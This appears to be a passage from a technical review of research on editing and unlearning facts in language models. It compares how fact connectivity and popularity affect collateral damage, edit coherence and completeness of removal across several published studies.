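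The opposite failure occurred across languages. When the experimenters edited a fact in English or Chinese in a bilingual model, the change often did not carry over to the other language, and the gradients for the two versions were nearly orthogonal. The model seems to store the two versions largely separately, so a developer who removed a fact in English might leave it intact in Chinese.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, found that activation overlap predicts disturbance better than gradient overlap. Their measure, CLaRE, is the cosine between two facts' activations at a single middle layer, taken at the last token of each subject's name. They edited facts in three models using five methods and recorded how much the model's output changed for other facts, including unrelated ones. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with CLaRE and 0.31 to 0.69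 with GradSim, which measures gradient overlap.

These figures probably overstate how well CLaRE would do on randomly chosen facts. Baser and colleagues selected pairs of facts to cover a wide range of disturbance, which tends to raise correlations. A layer-by-layer analysis in the same paper also gives lower figures for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71. A change in output is not always harmful, since the model may still give the right answer with a slightly different probability.

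CLaRE also measures a fact's centrality by counting the other facts whose activations overlap strongly with its own. Among 11,427 facts, the most central in GPT-J was that Kate Winslet is a British citizen, which had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 others. The next three were where Audrey Hepburn was born, died and was buried. None of these facts is central in the ordinary sense, since almost nothing follows from where Hepburn is buried, for example. Their scores may partly reflect how many facts about film stars the collection contains. Baser and colleagues suggest that editing such facts would cause widespread ripple effects, but they tested pairs of facts. They did not compare the total damage from editing Winslet's citizenship with that from editing a fact that overlaps strongly with few others.

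### Interference from an edit

The algebra of editing explains why overlap should matter. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) analyses ROME and several of its successors, which treat a weight matrix W in an MLP block as a lookup table. When the model reads a subject's name, the activations entering the matrix form a vector k, called a key. Multiplying the key by W gives a value, Wk, which later layers use to produce the answer. To edit a fact, these methods first find a value v that produces the new answer. They then add a correction to W so that k gives v and the values for existing keys change as little as possible in total.

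"As little as possible" is usually more than zero. If the edit moves the target's value by d = v − Wk, it moves the value for any other key k′ by p × d, where

p = (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

and C is a matrix that describes how the model's keys vary and correlate. So p measures the overlap between the two keys after a rescaling, much like the overlap in Zhang and colleagues' theorem about image generators. When p is 0, the other fact is unaffected. When p is 1, its value moves exactly as far as the target's. Deleting a fact instead of replacing it changes nothing in the formula, provided that v is the value for a blank or neutral answer.

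Interference also accumulates. If p is 0.01, one edit moves the other fact 1% as far as it moves the target. After 1,000 such edits, the other fact has moved ten times as far as one edit moves its target if the shifts all point in the same direction, or about a third as far if their directions are unrelated. Hu and colleagues use this accumulation to explain why ROME and MEMIT, a successor that can make many edits at once, ruin a model after dozens or hundreds of successive edits.

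They computed p for every pair among 128 subjects in 11 language models. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. Within a model family, larger models had more values close to zero. In the first layer of four models, p was above 0.95 for the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. Changing Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer would therefore make the model output French as Bukovsky's native language too.

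Hu and colleagues think that pairs like this overlap because their meanings are related. But Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also had a p of 1.00 in GPT-J's first layer. In both pairs, the two names end in the same characters, and a first layer can do little to combine a token with its context. The overlap may therefore come mainly from spelling, in which case a graph of facts would not have predicted it.

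Hu and colleagues call this overlap the fundamental reason that repeated editing fails. Their derivation makes that plausible, at least for editors of this kind. Their experiments show that the overlap exists but don't test whether changing it changes the damage.

### Can an editor avoid the interference?

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to protect other facts by restricting the correction. Adding a correction Δ to W leaves a fact's value unchanged if Δ multiplied by that fact's key is zero. Nobody can list every key a model uses, so they compute keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions along which these keys are close to zero. These directions are the eigenvectors of the keys' covariance matrix with eigenvalues below 0.01, and the space they span is known as the null space. AlphaEdit projects every correction onto this space before adding it to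 the weights. The protection is approximate even for the keys they computed, because eigenvalues of exactly zero are rare.

AlphaEdit made edits more effective and more specific than MEMIT did, but it still disturbed related facts. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the model preferred the new answer for 98.9% of the edited facts with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. Its score on questions about closely related subjects fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT.

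The results were less favourable in the GPT-J test described earlier, where AlphaEdit lost 71.2% of the facts that should have stayed, the most of the five editors. Many of these facts are about the same subject as the edit. The editor takes the key at the subject's name, so DiCaprio's citizenship and his birthplace probably have very similar keys. If so, a correction that changes the value for one will also change the value for the other, unless the developer has put the birthplace on the protected list. A list of random Wikipedia facts is unlikely to include it.

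The null space can also hold only a limited number of edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested rated the new answer as more likely than the old one only about half the time, no better than chance. By 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 98% and Llama 3 8B had partly recovered, but the other two had not. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether GPT-J's recovery is real or a quirk of the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by the end.

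AlphaEdit also failed on the newer models Phi-3 and Gemma 2, even at 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Gemma 2 breaks the method's assumptions because it rescales the output of each MLP block, so a correction to the matrix no longer has a linear effect.

### Representation shattering

With real facts, it is often unclear what else an edit should change. For example, if an edit makes someone a Syrian citizen, it is unclear whether it should also make them an Arabic speaker, since a person can become a citizen without learning the language. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, avoided this problem by inventing a small world in which every fact follows from a known structure. They arranged 2,048 entities in a ring, then arranged the same entities in two more rings, each in a different random order. Each ring has eight relations, which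 link an entity to its neighbours one to four steps away in both directions, making 24 relations in all.

Nishi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through this network, with each walk alternating between entities and the relations that connect them. The model recalled 94% to 99% of the facts, depending on the ring. It also correctly answered 79% to 94% of questions that combined two relations in ways it had not seen in training, so it had learned more than a list of facts. When they plotted the activations for the entities under a given relation, the points formed a ring in the correct order.

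They then used editors to insert false facts. An edit of distance 1 replaces the right answer with the entity next to it on the ring, and an edit of distance 4 replaces it with one four steps away. The table gives the average fall in recall, in percentage points, on a ring that was neither edited nor among the facts the editor was meant to protect.

| Editor | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
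|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.9 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PMET | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

Inserting a single false fact could destroy most of the model's knowledge. For every editor, the damage grew with the distance between the false answer and the true one, but most of the increase came between one step and two. Hu and colleagues' formula predicts the growth with distance. Neighbours on the ring have similar activations, so replacing one with another requires only a small change d, while a more distant answer requires a larger one. The interference with every other fact, p × d, grows in proportion. The formula does not obviously explain why the damage jumps so suddenly between one step and two.

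The plots also showed the ring losing its shape, which Nishi and colleagues call representation shattering. They measured it by calculating how much the edit changed the distances between the activations for every pair of entities. In a separate set of edits that corrected the model's own mistakes, this distortion accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. Even these corrections reduced recall, by about 22 points on average with ROME. Nishi and colleagues consider the link between distortion and lost accuracy strong evidence that shattering causes the loss, though not proof. A large change to the weights could also cause both the shattering and the loss.

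The damage spread beyond the edited ring. With ROME, recall at distance 2 fell by 67.0 points on both the edited ring and the ring unrelated to the edit. The rings share their entities, and the model has only 24 dimensions to represent all 2,048 of them, so almost all the representations overlap and an edit is unlikely to stay local. Large language models have far more dimensions, and damage on this scale from a single edit would be surprising in one.

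Nishi and colleagues therefore looked for the same pattern in larger models, using the months of the year, which also form a ring in the activations. They used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to Llama 3 8B, such as changing the month that comes eight months after January from September to August (distance 1), July (distance 2) or June (distance 3). As the distance increased, the ring became more distorted and the model's accuracy gradually declined on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. The ring also became more distorted with distance in Mamba 2.8B, which is not a transformer, but they could not run the accuracy test on that model.

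For facts that don't form a ring, the effect of distance was weaker. Nishi and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place each of 25 European cities in a different country. Choosing the country farthest away in the model's activations caused on average only 1.15 times as much distortion as choosing the closest.

Distance in these experiments describes the change made to a fact, not the fact's place in the network. Every entity on Nishi and colleagues' rings has the same 24 relations, and every month has one month before it and one after it, so no target was more central than any other by number of links. The experiments support the idea that damage spreads through structure that facts share, but testing whether central facts are harder to change requires a network in which some facts have more connections than others.

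## Are facts at the centre of a knowledge network harder to change?

Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Popularity*, built a network like that from invented facts. They made up 200 entities and 50 relations and used them to build two graphs. In one, every possible link was equally likely, so most entities had similar numbers of links. In the other, a few hubs had far more links than the rest, as in many real networks. They trained small language models on each graph until the models got about 99% of the facts right. Then they used ROME to delete one fact about an entity by changing the answer to a special "deleted" entity, and measured how far accuracy fell across the whole graph.

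In the graph with hubs, accuracy fell further when the deleted fact was about an entity with more links. The correlation ranged from 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the number of layers in the model. In the even graph, it was only 0.21 to 0.30. The drops in accuracy were small, averaging less than 0.1 percentage points per deleted fact and reaching about 1.1 points at worst.

Much of this result may arise simply because a hub has more facts that can be damaged. ROME makes its correction at the subject's name, so the facts most at risk are probably the others about the same subject. If each deletion destroyed a tenth of the facts about its subject and nothing else, the total damage would rise in proportion to the number of links, even though a fact about a hub would be at no greater risk than a fact about any other subject. Takahashi and colleagues don't separate damage to the subject's own facts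 from damage elsewhere. Hubs also appear in more of the training sentences, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of links from the effect of frequency.

Two larger studies that used real facts seem to disagree. Luo and colleagues conclude that central knowledge is the hardest to change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* that well-connected facts are the easiest to overturn.

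### Root, intermediate and leaf targets

Luo and colleagues measured centrality by breadth in a hierarchy, and mainly tested whether a model gave the new answer after a change. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, on targets in biology, economics, history and physics. For editing they used AlphaEdit, which tries to confine each change to directions that other facts don't use. For unlearning they used ReLearn, which they set up to train the model on a replacement answer. They gave each method 1 to 10,000 training examples aimed at the root, intermediate or leaf level.

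They report that edits to root targets have a lower maximum accuracy than edits to leaves, and attribute this to the need to carry a change through to everything beneath the root. They also report that leaf edits can reach near-perfect accuracy with fewer examples.

The clearest support comes from an additional test with MEND, an editing method that trains a second network to turn ordinary gradients into local edits. The table shows the percentage of questions that models answered correctly after MEND used 1,000 or 10,000 examples.

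| Subject | Root, 1,000 | Root, 10,000 | Intermediate, 1,000 | Intermediate, 10,000 | Leaf, 1,000 | Leaf, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 38.9 | 20.3 | 35.1 | 18.7 | 46.2 | 40.5 |
| Economics | 41.3 | 30.2 | 45.7 | 28.3 | 54.1 | 53.2 |
| Physics | 28.7 | 15.2 | 25.4 | 13.4 | 27.7 | 30.3 |
| History | 12.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 | 5.7 | 15.3 | 14.8 |

Leaves scored higher than roots in 19 of 20 comparisons across the five training set sizes and four subjects. The gap was widest at 10,000 examples, mostly because the extra training made root and intermediate scores much worse while leaf scores barely changed.

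But intermediate targets scored below roots in 17 of the 20 comparisons. If breadth made a target harder to change, they would have scored between roots and leaves. The subject also mattered more than the level. Leaf targets in history did much worse than root targets in economics.

The main experiments with AlphaEdit don't show the pattern at all. Averaging the published scores for all 13 models and four subjects after 100 examples gives 28.5% for root targets, 28.5% for intermediate ones and 24.8% for leaves. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. The highest individual score was indeed for a leaf, but it was 83.3%, which is not near-perfect, and most were far lower. The scores are all multiples of 1/24, so each probably rests on only 24 questions. (The published unlearning scores for the Mistral and Gemma models also repeat the editing scores almost exactly, which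 is hard to explain if they come from two different methods.)

Edits at the root also did no more damage to unrelated knowledge than edits at a leaf. In Llama 3.2 1B, 1,000 examples aimed at a leaf reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions from about 44% to about 25% for targets from all four subjects. Examples aimed at the root caused that drop for targets from only one subject.

A more basic problem is that the three levels may not differ in centrality. GPT-4o assigned them, and in the worked examples they are kinds of question about a single fact rather than separate facts. For the discovery of the DNA double helix, the root questions include when it happened and who made it, while the leaf questions include how it affected forensic science. A low score at the root might mean that broad concepts resist change, or just that the root questions were harder. To compare a central fact with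 a peripheral one, the experimenters would have to edit both.

Luo and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of where edits spread too far. Their introduction places the problem especially at higher levels, but their results place it especially at lower ones. Their measure could not settle this, because it is the share of multi-hop questions that the model gets wrong after an edit, and they intended those questions to test consequences that *should* change. A model that missed every consequence would therefore get the highest possible score for spreading the edit too far.

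### What nearby updates overturn

Zhang and colleagues built a graph, FACTPROP, that is closer to the everyday idea of a knowledge network. They had a language model propose facts, checked them against Wikidata, and kept relations with one main answer, such as a country's capital. The graph has 100,015 entities joined by 432,562 facts.

They measure a fact's centrality by the in-degree of its answer, which is the number of facts in the graph with that answer. They call this popularity. The score belongs to the answer rather than the whole fact, so the fact that an obscure company has its headquarters in Paris would count as popular. In-degree is mostly distinct from popularity in text. Its rank correlation was 0.31 with how often an entity's name appears in Wikipedia and 0.24 with views of the entity's page. For example, at least 15 facts in the graph have the answer "assembly language",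 but the term occurs only once in the Wikipedia sample.

For each update, they trained a model to give a false answer, such as Lyon for the capital of France. The training set had 150 questions about the new answer and 500 others to limit side effects. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. They then looked at facts between one and five hops from the target, sampling up to 30 at each distance and keeping those the model had answered correctly before the update. The flip rate at distance d is

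FR = F / C

where C is the number of facts kept at that distance and F is the number the model gets wrong after the update. A flip is collateral damage, so the flip rate tests whether the update is specific.

The four models tested had between 2 billion and 31 billion parameters. Across all distances, the flip rate ranged from 21% in Gemma 4 31B to 52% in Qwen3.5-9B. In every model, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare ones, whether the update concerned a popular fact or a rare one. Popular facts therefore seem more fragile, in that training on something else is more likely to make the model get them wrong.

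Zhang and colleagues also found that updating a popular fact generally overturned more of the facts around it, but this evidence is weaker. The pattern was consistent only in Qwen3.5-9B, and in a later breakdown for the same model, updates to rare facts overturned more of the facts tested (85.1%) than updates to popular facts did (80.5%). Each group contained only ten updates, so neither result is secure.

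### Why are popular facts fragile?

One possible explanation is that the model confuses similar names. An update about Apple Inc., the computer company, might disturb a fact about Apple Corps, the Beatles' company. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing the spelling of names in about 139,000 pairs of an updated entity and a nearby one. The flip rate was 63.5% when the names were at least 80% similar, against about 35% when they were less than 40% similar, but the very similar names made up less than 1% of the pairs. Among facts at the same distance from the same update, the correlation between name similarity and flipping averaged almost exactly zero.

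This rules out spelling as the main cause, but not overlap in general. Two names can be spelled differently and still produce similar activations, as two film stars' names might. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their link counts with activation or gradient overlap, so links may predict damage only because well-connected facts also have more overlapping representations.

They did look for a difference inside the models, by measuring attention to an entity's name as the model begins its answer. (A transformer uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens.) For facts one hop away, updates to popular facts changed this attention more than updates to rare facts did. The average changes were 0.96 for popular facts and 0.85 for rare ones in the smallest model, 0.42 and 0.19 in Qwen3.5-9B, and 0.14 and 0.10 in Gemma. These results fit the idea that popular facts share pathways with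 many others. At greater distances the results were mixed, and in the smallest model updates to rare facts mostly changed attention more. The analysis doesn't show that the change in attention causes the errors.

The type of relation could also explain part of the result. Many facts have countries as their answers, so questions about countries tend to have popular answers. Suppose an update uses 150 questions to train a model to say that a company is based in Canada. If the model starts answering "Canada" to other questions about countries, many popular facts will flip because their answers are countries, not because they are well connected. Answers about who developed a video game would be less likely to flip. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that relation type may contribute, and that in-degree does not measure how often the complete fact appears in text. They propose separating these influences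 in future work.

### Protecting popular facts

If popular facts are fragile, protecting them during an update might reduce the damage. PopAnchor, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, adds a penalty to training:

total loss = update loss + 0.1 × anchor loss

The update loss measures how poorly the model produces the new answers. The anchor loss measures how far its answers to a small set of popular questions have moved from the original model's. These anchor questions come from parts of the graph that have no path to the facts around the update, so the method is not tested on the facts it was trained to preserve.

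Zhang and colleagues compared anchors chosen in different ways, with 100 questions in each set. In Qwen3.5-9B, the average flip rate was 79.8% without anchors, 74.7% with random ones, 71.6% with rare ones and 68.0% with popular ones. Even five popular anchors helped. However, rare anchors did better than random ones, when they should have done worse if protection simply improved with popularity.

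The advantage also appeared in tests with edits from two public collections, CounterFact and MQuAKE-CF. The experimenters made 100 edits at a time and checked facts about entities that appeared in neither the edits nor the anchors. The table gives the flip rates as percentages.

| Edits and model | No anchors | Random | Rare | Similar to the updates | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.9 | 76.4 | 86.3 | 79.6 | 72.1 |
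| CounterFact, Gemma 4 31B | 76.5 | 68.5 | 65.9 | 77.7 | 55.7 |
| MQuAKE-CF, Qwen3.5-9B | 89.7 | 48.3 | 69.8 | 50.7 | 41.4 |
| MQuAKE-CF, Gemma 4 31B | 9.3 | 35.1 | 17.5 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

Popular anchors did best in every row, so a developer who can protect only a few facts has some reason to choose well-connected ones. This does not establish that connections make facts fragile, because questions with popular answers may be a better sample of what the model knows.

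Given the rates without anchors, "propagates" may be the wrong word. In three of the four rows, training overturned more than three-quarters of the facts tested, none of which involved an updated entity. On FACTPROP, the flip rate in Qwen3.5-9B was 93.9% at one hop and still 74.6% at five. Some of the damage declines with distance, but most of it looks like general forgetting, which would also affect facts with no link to the update. Popular facts could be more vulnerable to that forgetting without passing errors to one another.

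### Easy to disturb, hard to change coherently

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Any wrong answer counts as a flip, so a fact is fragile if training on other facts easily displaces its answer. A successful edit requires one particular new answer, and a coherent edit also requires the model to give that answer however the question is phrased and to adjust everything that follows from it. A central fact could therefore be both fragile and hard to change coherently.

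Central facts would be harder to edit coherently simply because they have more consequences, even if each consequence were no harder to update than any other. Suppose each consequence of a new fact has a 95% chance of coming out right, independently of the others. All of them would come out right 77% of the time for an edit with five consequences, but only 8% of the time for an edit with 50.

Some evidence suggests that central facts are harder to replace completely, even when an edit appears to have worked. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024) grouped edits by the number of links the entity has in Wikidata. On direct questions about the edited fact, the editing methods ROME and MEMIT succeeded almost as often for well-connected entities as for others. On rephrased questions, success for the best-connected entities fell about 21 points below the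 average for ROME and 13 points for MEMIT. Grouping by views of the entity's Wikipedia page gave smaller gaps, of 14 and 11 points.

Ma and colleagues also found that discussing related knowledge can undo an edit. They used MEMIT to change 50 facts in a Llama 2 model and had GPT-4 chat with it about neighbouring topics. In 38% of the conversations, the model first gave the new answer and later went back to the old one. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, and the model gave confused answers when the conversation turned to his career as a biologist. The experiment did not compare central facts with peripheral ones, but if a fact had more neighbours, more topics could bring back the old answer.

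How reliably the model recalled each fact before editing could account for part of the gap on rephrased questions. Even with examples in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 recalled only 57% of the original facts in CounterFact, the dataset these edits came from. Ma and colleagues found that it tended to recall popular facts better. An edit to an obscure fact may still work on rephrased questions because the model had no old answer to give instead.

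RippleEdits includes both central and peripheral subjects. Its popular subjects appear in an average of 115 Wikidata facts each, and its randomly chosen subjects appear in an average of 13. After Cohen and colleagues edited GPT-J with ROME, the model correctly drew 53.8% of the logical consequences for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. In LLaMA, the figures were 54.3% and 22.0%.

However, when the new fact was in the prompt and the weights stayed the same, LLaMA also did worse on popular subjects, with its score falling from 71.1% to 57.2%. Some questions about popular subjects must therefore be harder whatever the method, and only part of ROME's 32-point drop can come from changing the weights.

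The same comparison gives cleaner evidence that facts about popular subjects are more fragile. When ROME edited LLaMA, 38.9% of the unrelated facts about random subjects survived, against 20.6% for popular subjects. When the new fact was put in the prompt instead, more survived for popular subjects (78.0% against 69.6%), so harder questions about popular subjects can't explain ROME's result. But the effect did not appear in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, and ROME preserved about 51% in both groups there. In GPT-2, when a question had several right answers, adding a new one was less likely to delete the others if the subject was popular.

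How easily a fact changes can depend on the method used to change it. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) finds that a model's answers about entities with many links in YAGO, another database of facts, are hard to change with text in the prompt, while answers about entities with few links vary widely in how easily they change. A false statement in the prompt may therefore have little effect on a model's answers about a familiar entity, even if a change to the model's weights makes it get facts about that entity wrong.

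None of these experiments measured both fragility and resistance to coherent change on the same facts. Zhang and colleagues checked whether each model had learned its new answer, but they didn't compare the success rates for popular and rare facts. Making that comparison on FACTPROP, with rephrased questions and questions about consequences, would test whether the facts that flip most easily are also the hardest to rewrite coherently. The comparison would need to match facts by relation type and by how confident the model was in them beforehand, since differences in either could produce the same pattern even if a fact's position in the knowledge network had no effect.

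## Are well-connected facts harder to unlearn?

Several studies report that popular facts are harder to unlearn than obscure ones, but some of them measured how often a fact appears in text rather than how many connections it has. The fragility of popular facts might instead make them easier to unlearn, since unlearning only requires the old answer to disappear.

### Closer knowledge suffers more

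In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) created a test that many later studies use. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned two small models on the results. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and remember the rest. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

Most of the methods Maini and colleagues tested use gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the right answers less likely. A variant called gradient difference combines this with ordinary training on the retain set. When they used gradient difference to make Llama 2 7B forget ten invented authors, the model's other knowledge suffered more the closer it was to those authors. Scores fell sharply on questions about the remaining invented authors, fell less on questions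 about real authors, and barely changed on general facts about the world.

This is evidence that unlearning is less specific for closely related knowledge, although closeness here was judged by topic, not measured inside the model. The model also learned about the invented authors during a brief round of fine-tuning, which may make that knowledge more fragile than its knowledge of real authors. Comparing real authors with general facts avoids this problem because the model learned both in its original training, and unlearning still did more damage to the closer knowledge, about real authors.

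### Frequent facts leave more behind

Maini and colleagues were more optimistic about making a model forget a person who appears in a single Wikipedia article than a former president or a pop star. Krishnan and colleagues tested this idea with their biographies of 10,000 invented people. In the training text, one group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, with different wording each time. They trained four small models on this text, then used gradient ascent to remove the answers to questions about either the frequent or the infrequent people.

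In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both groups. But the model still completed the biographies of the frequent people about 20 percentage points more accurately than those of the other group. The same pattern appeared in larger models and with a second unlearning method. Training the models to reply "I don't know" did not produce it, since that left almost all the biographies intact in both groups.

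Repetition alone made removal less complete. Both groups had the same kinds of facts in their biographies, so differences in how well connected the facts were are unlikely to explain the gap.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect for real facts in OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public. France and Paris occur close together about 18 million times in that text, and Aruba and Oranjestad about 44,000 times. For the same loss of general performance, the model's answers about frequent facts usually worsened less than its answers about rare ones. When its answers about frequent facts did worsen, the model could still recognise the right answer as true when shown it. But France also has more connections than Aruba, so this experiment doesn't show whether frequency or connections explain the effect.

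Borisiuk and colleagues found that the effect of popularity can reverse. They collected 28,600 facts that Llama 3.1 8B already knew and scored each by the "sitelinks" of its subject and answer. These links lead from a Wikidata entry to pages about the same thing on Wikipedia and its sister sites, so they measure fame more than connections between facts. The researchers then unlearned popular or rare facts about cities from the original model and from a copy they had fine-tuned on all 28,600 facts. The table shows the accuracy of the answers before and after gradient ascent, as judged by another language model on a scale from 0 to 1.

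| Version and target | Target facts, before | Target facts, after | Change on facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, popular | 0.915 | 0.804 | −0.087 |
| Original, rare | 0.584 | 0.368 | −0.169 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.862 | 0.261 | −0.307 |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.773 | 0.507 | −0.020 |

In the original model, popular facts were harder to unlearn than rare ones. In the fine-tuned model, popular facts lost more than twice as much accuracy as rare ones, and removing them caused far more collateral damage. Two other unlearning methods gave the same pattern. These figures are for one learning rate, and at lower rates popular facts were harder to unlearn in the fine-tuned model too. Whether popular facts are harder to unlearn therefore depends on how the model learned them and on the learning rate used to unlearn them.

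Borisiuk and colleagues also conclude that the original model sometimes relearned popular facts during unlearning. Their evidence is that its answers came to share more words with the reference answers. But the judged accuracy of those answers fell, so the model may only have started phrasing them more like the reference answers.

Because of this reversal, the results of the experiments on connections described below may not apply to facts a model learned in its original training. Most of those experiments fine-tuned a model on the target facts before trying to remove them.

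### Contracts between invented companies

Qiu and colleagues first looked for connections among the invented authors in TOFU, but found almost none except shared countries of birth. Nine were American, while some countries had only one author. Even after the researchers gave the American authors friends, teachers and co-authors among the others, unlearning them was only slightly harder than unlearning the isolated ones. The researchers built their collection of contracts to create stronger connections.

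They scored each attempt at unlearning by its distance from a perfect result:

deviation = 100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²)

F is the overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers it should have forgotten, and R is the same overlap for the answers it should have kept. A perfect removal scores 0, and a model that forgets nothing scores about 100.

The main test compared the contract between companies A and B, which has a link score of 14, with the one between A and C, which has a link score of 8. Qiu and colleagues tried five unlearning methods on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The better-connected contract had the worse deviation in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and model. With gradient difference on Llama 2, the deviation was 65.6 for the better-connected contract and 29.4 for the other, but in some other combinations the two differed by only a point or two.

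The deviation combines completeness and specificity, which are also scored separately. For the better-connected contract, the model reproduced more of the answers it should have forgotten in 13 of the 15 combinations, and fewer of the answers it should have kept in 11 of them. The evidence that connections make removal less complete is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence that they make it less specific.

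In a second test, Qiu and colleagues varied the density of the whole network. They created three groups of ten companies, with 9, 21 and 45 contracts respectively, and removed randomly chosen contracts from each. Deviation was higher in the densest group than in the sparsest in 13 of 15 combinations. Density had almost no effect on one method, DPO, which trains the model to prefer replies such as "I don't know" to the correct answer, instead of only making the correct answer less likely.

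This is the most direct evidence that links make unlearning harder, because the experimenters chose the links themselves. However, the main test compares just two contracts, and the design may have produced some of the effect. Company B signed six other contracts, all of which the model should remember, while company C signed no others. If a company's address is the same in all its contracts, the model is supposed to both forget B's address and remember it. A model that still gave the address would score worse on forgetting, even though a sensible removal would keep it.

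Qiu and colleagues also put two famous names, Goldman Sachs and William Shakespeare, into the dense network. Contracts involving Goldman Sachs were usually harder to unlearn, which they attribute to the bank having more connections. But they judged its connections by counting web search results, which measures popularity, and a comparison of two names can't show which property mattered.

### Facts that follow from other facts

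Connections between facts can also make removal incomplete, regardless of the unlearning method. Suppose a model forgets that Camila Flores has a child called Wyatt Ross, but still knows that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Wyatt's father. Anyone who gets those two facts from the model can work out the missing one. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) therefore count a fact as deeply unlearned only if it can't be deduced from the facts that remain.

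The researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules for deducing facts from other facts, such as that the child of a woman's husband is her child. For each fact to be unlearned, they looked for minimal sets of facts whose removal would make it impossible to deduce that fact from the rest. More than half of the facts they checked had between 6 and 17 such sets. They then tested four unlearning methods on four models. They compared the facts each method removed with the minimal set those facts matched best, and scored the method by how much of that set it removed and how many other facts it left intact.

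Every method either left enough facts to deduce the target or destroyed more than 20% of the irrelevant facts, even though the task was to remove only one fact. Larger models did better, which Wu and colleagues attribute to their better grasp of how facts relate.

By this definition, a fact that follows from many others must be harder to remove cleanly. If it follows from five separate pairs of facts, the developer has to remove at least one fact from each pair, or five facts besides the target. No improvement in technique can avoid this. But the definition requires more than retraining from scratch would achieve, since a model that had never read about Camila's child could still deduce the fact. Whether that deduction counts as a failure depends on why the developer wants the fact removed, and it matters a great deal for a secret but less for a mistaken belief.

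The direction of a fact's links also matters. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) points out that editing has to follow a changed fact forward to its consequences, while deep unlearning has to trace a fact back to the premises that support it. A fact can have many consequences and few supporting premises, or the reverse. Counting a fact's links does not separate consequences from premises, so the count could predict difficulty for editing but not for unlearning.

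### Harry Potter and the US Senate

Shah and colleagues ran the largest study of whether connections predict what survives unlearning. Besides their graph of the Harry Potter books, they built one of US senators from 2000 to 2010. It has 1,550 entities, with 53,835 links between those that appear together in Wikipedia articles. They wrote or borrowed 300 prompts for each subject and had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt three times, as an emotional appeal, a logical argument and a request from an authority. They tested four models with 2.7 billion to 13 billion parameters.

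Their main measure of centrality, the distance-weighted count of names in a prompt, has the formula

score(x) = Σ freq(n) × 0.85^hops(n)

Here freq(n) is the number of times the prompt x mentions entity n, and hops(n) is the distance from n to the nearest "anchor". The anchors are major characters in one graph and prominent senators in the other. Mentioning an anchor once adds 1 to the score, and mentioning an entity two hops from the nearest anchor once adds about 0.72.

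In practice, this score is probably close to a count of names. An average entity has about 55 links in the Harry Potter graph and about 69 in the Senate graph, so most are likely to be within a hop or two of an anchor. (Shah and colleagues also give a score of 71.2 for one prompt, which by their formula would require at least 72 mentions of names. They may have calculated some scores differently.)

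They compared two ways of unlearning. One is WHP, named after *Who's Harry Potter?*, the 2023 paper in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich introduced it. The developer first trains a copy of the model on more of the target text. Comparing the copy's predictions with the original's shows which words depend on knowledge of the subject. The developer then replaces those words with generic ones and trains the original model on the edited text. For example, a sentence about where Hermione went to school might end with "the local academy" instead of "Hogwarts". This trains the model to give a different answer without directly penalising the old one.

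GA+KL directly penalises the old answer. "GA" is gradient ascent on the forget set, and "KL" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. Training minimises

−(prediction error on the forget set) + 0.1 × (KL divergence from the original model on the retain set)

The first term gets smaller as the model's predictions about the target get worse. The second term grows if its predictions about other text drift from what they were. In this study, GA+KL reduced recall on direct questions more than WHP did, by 27 to 42 percentage points compared with 5 to 30.

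The correlation between score and recall was 0.39 to 0.51 before unlearning and 0.16 to 0.33 after WHP. After GA+KL, it was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25. This reversal is consistent but small, since even a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

### Why the sign might change

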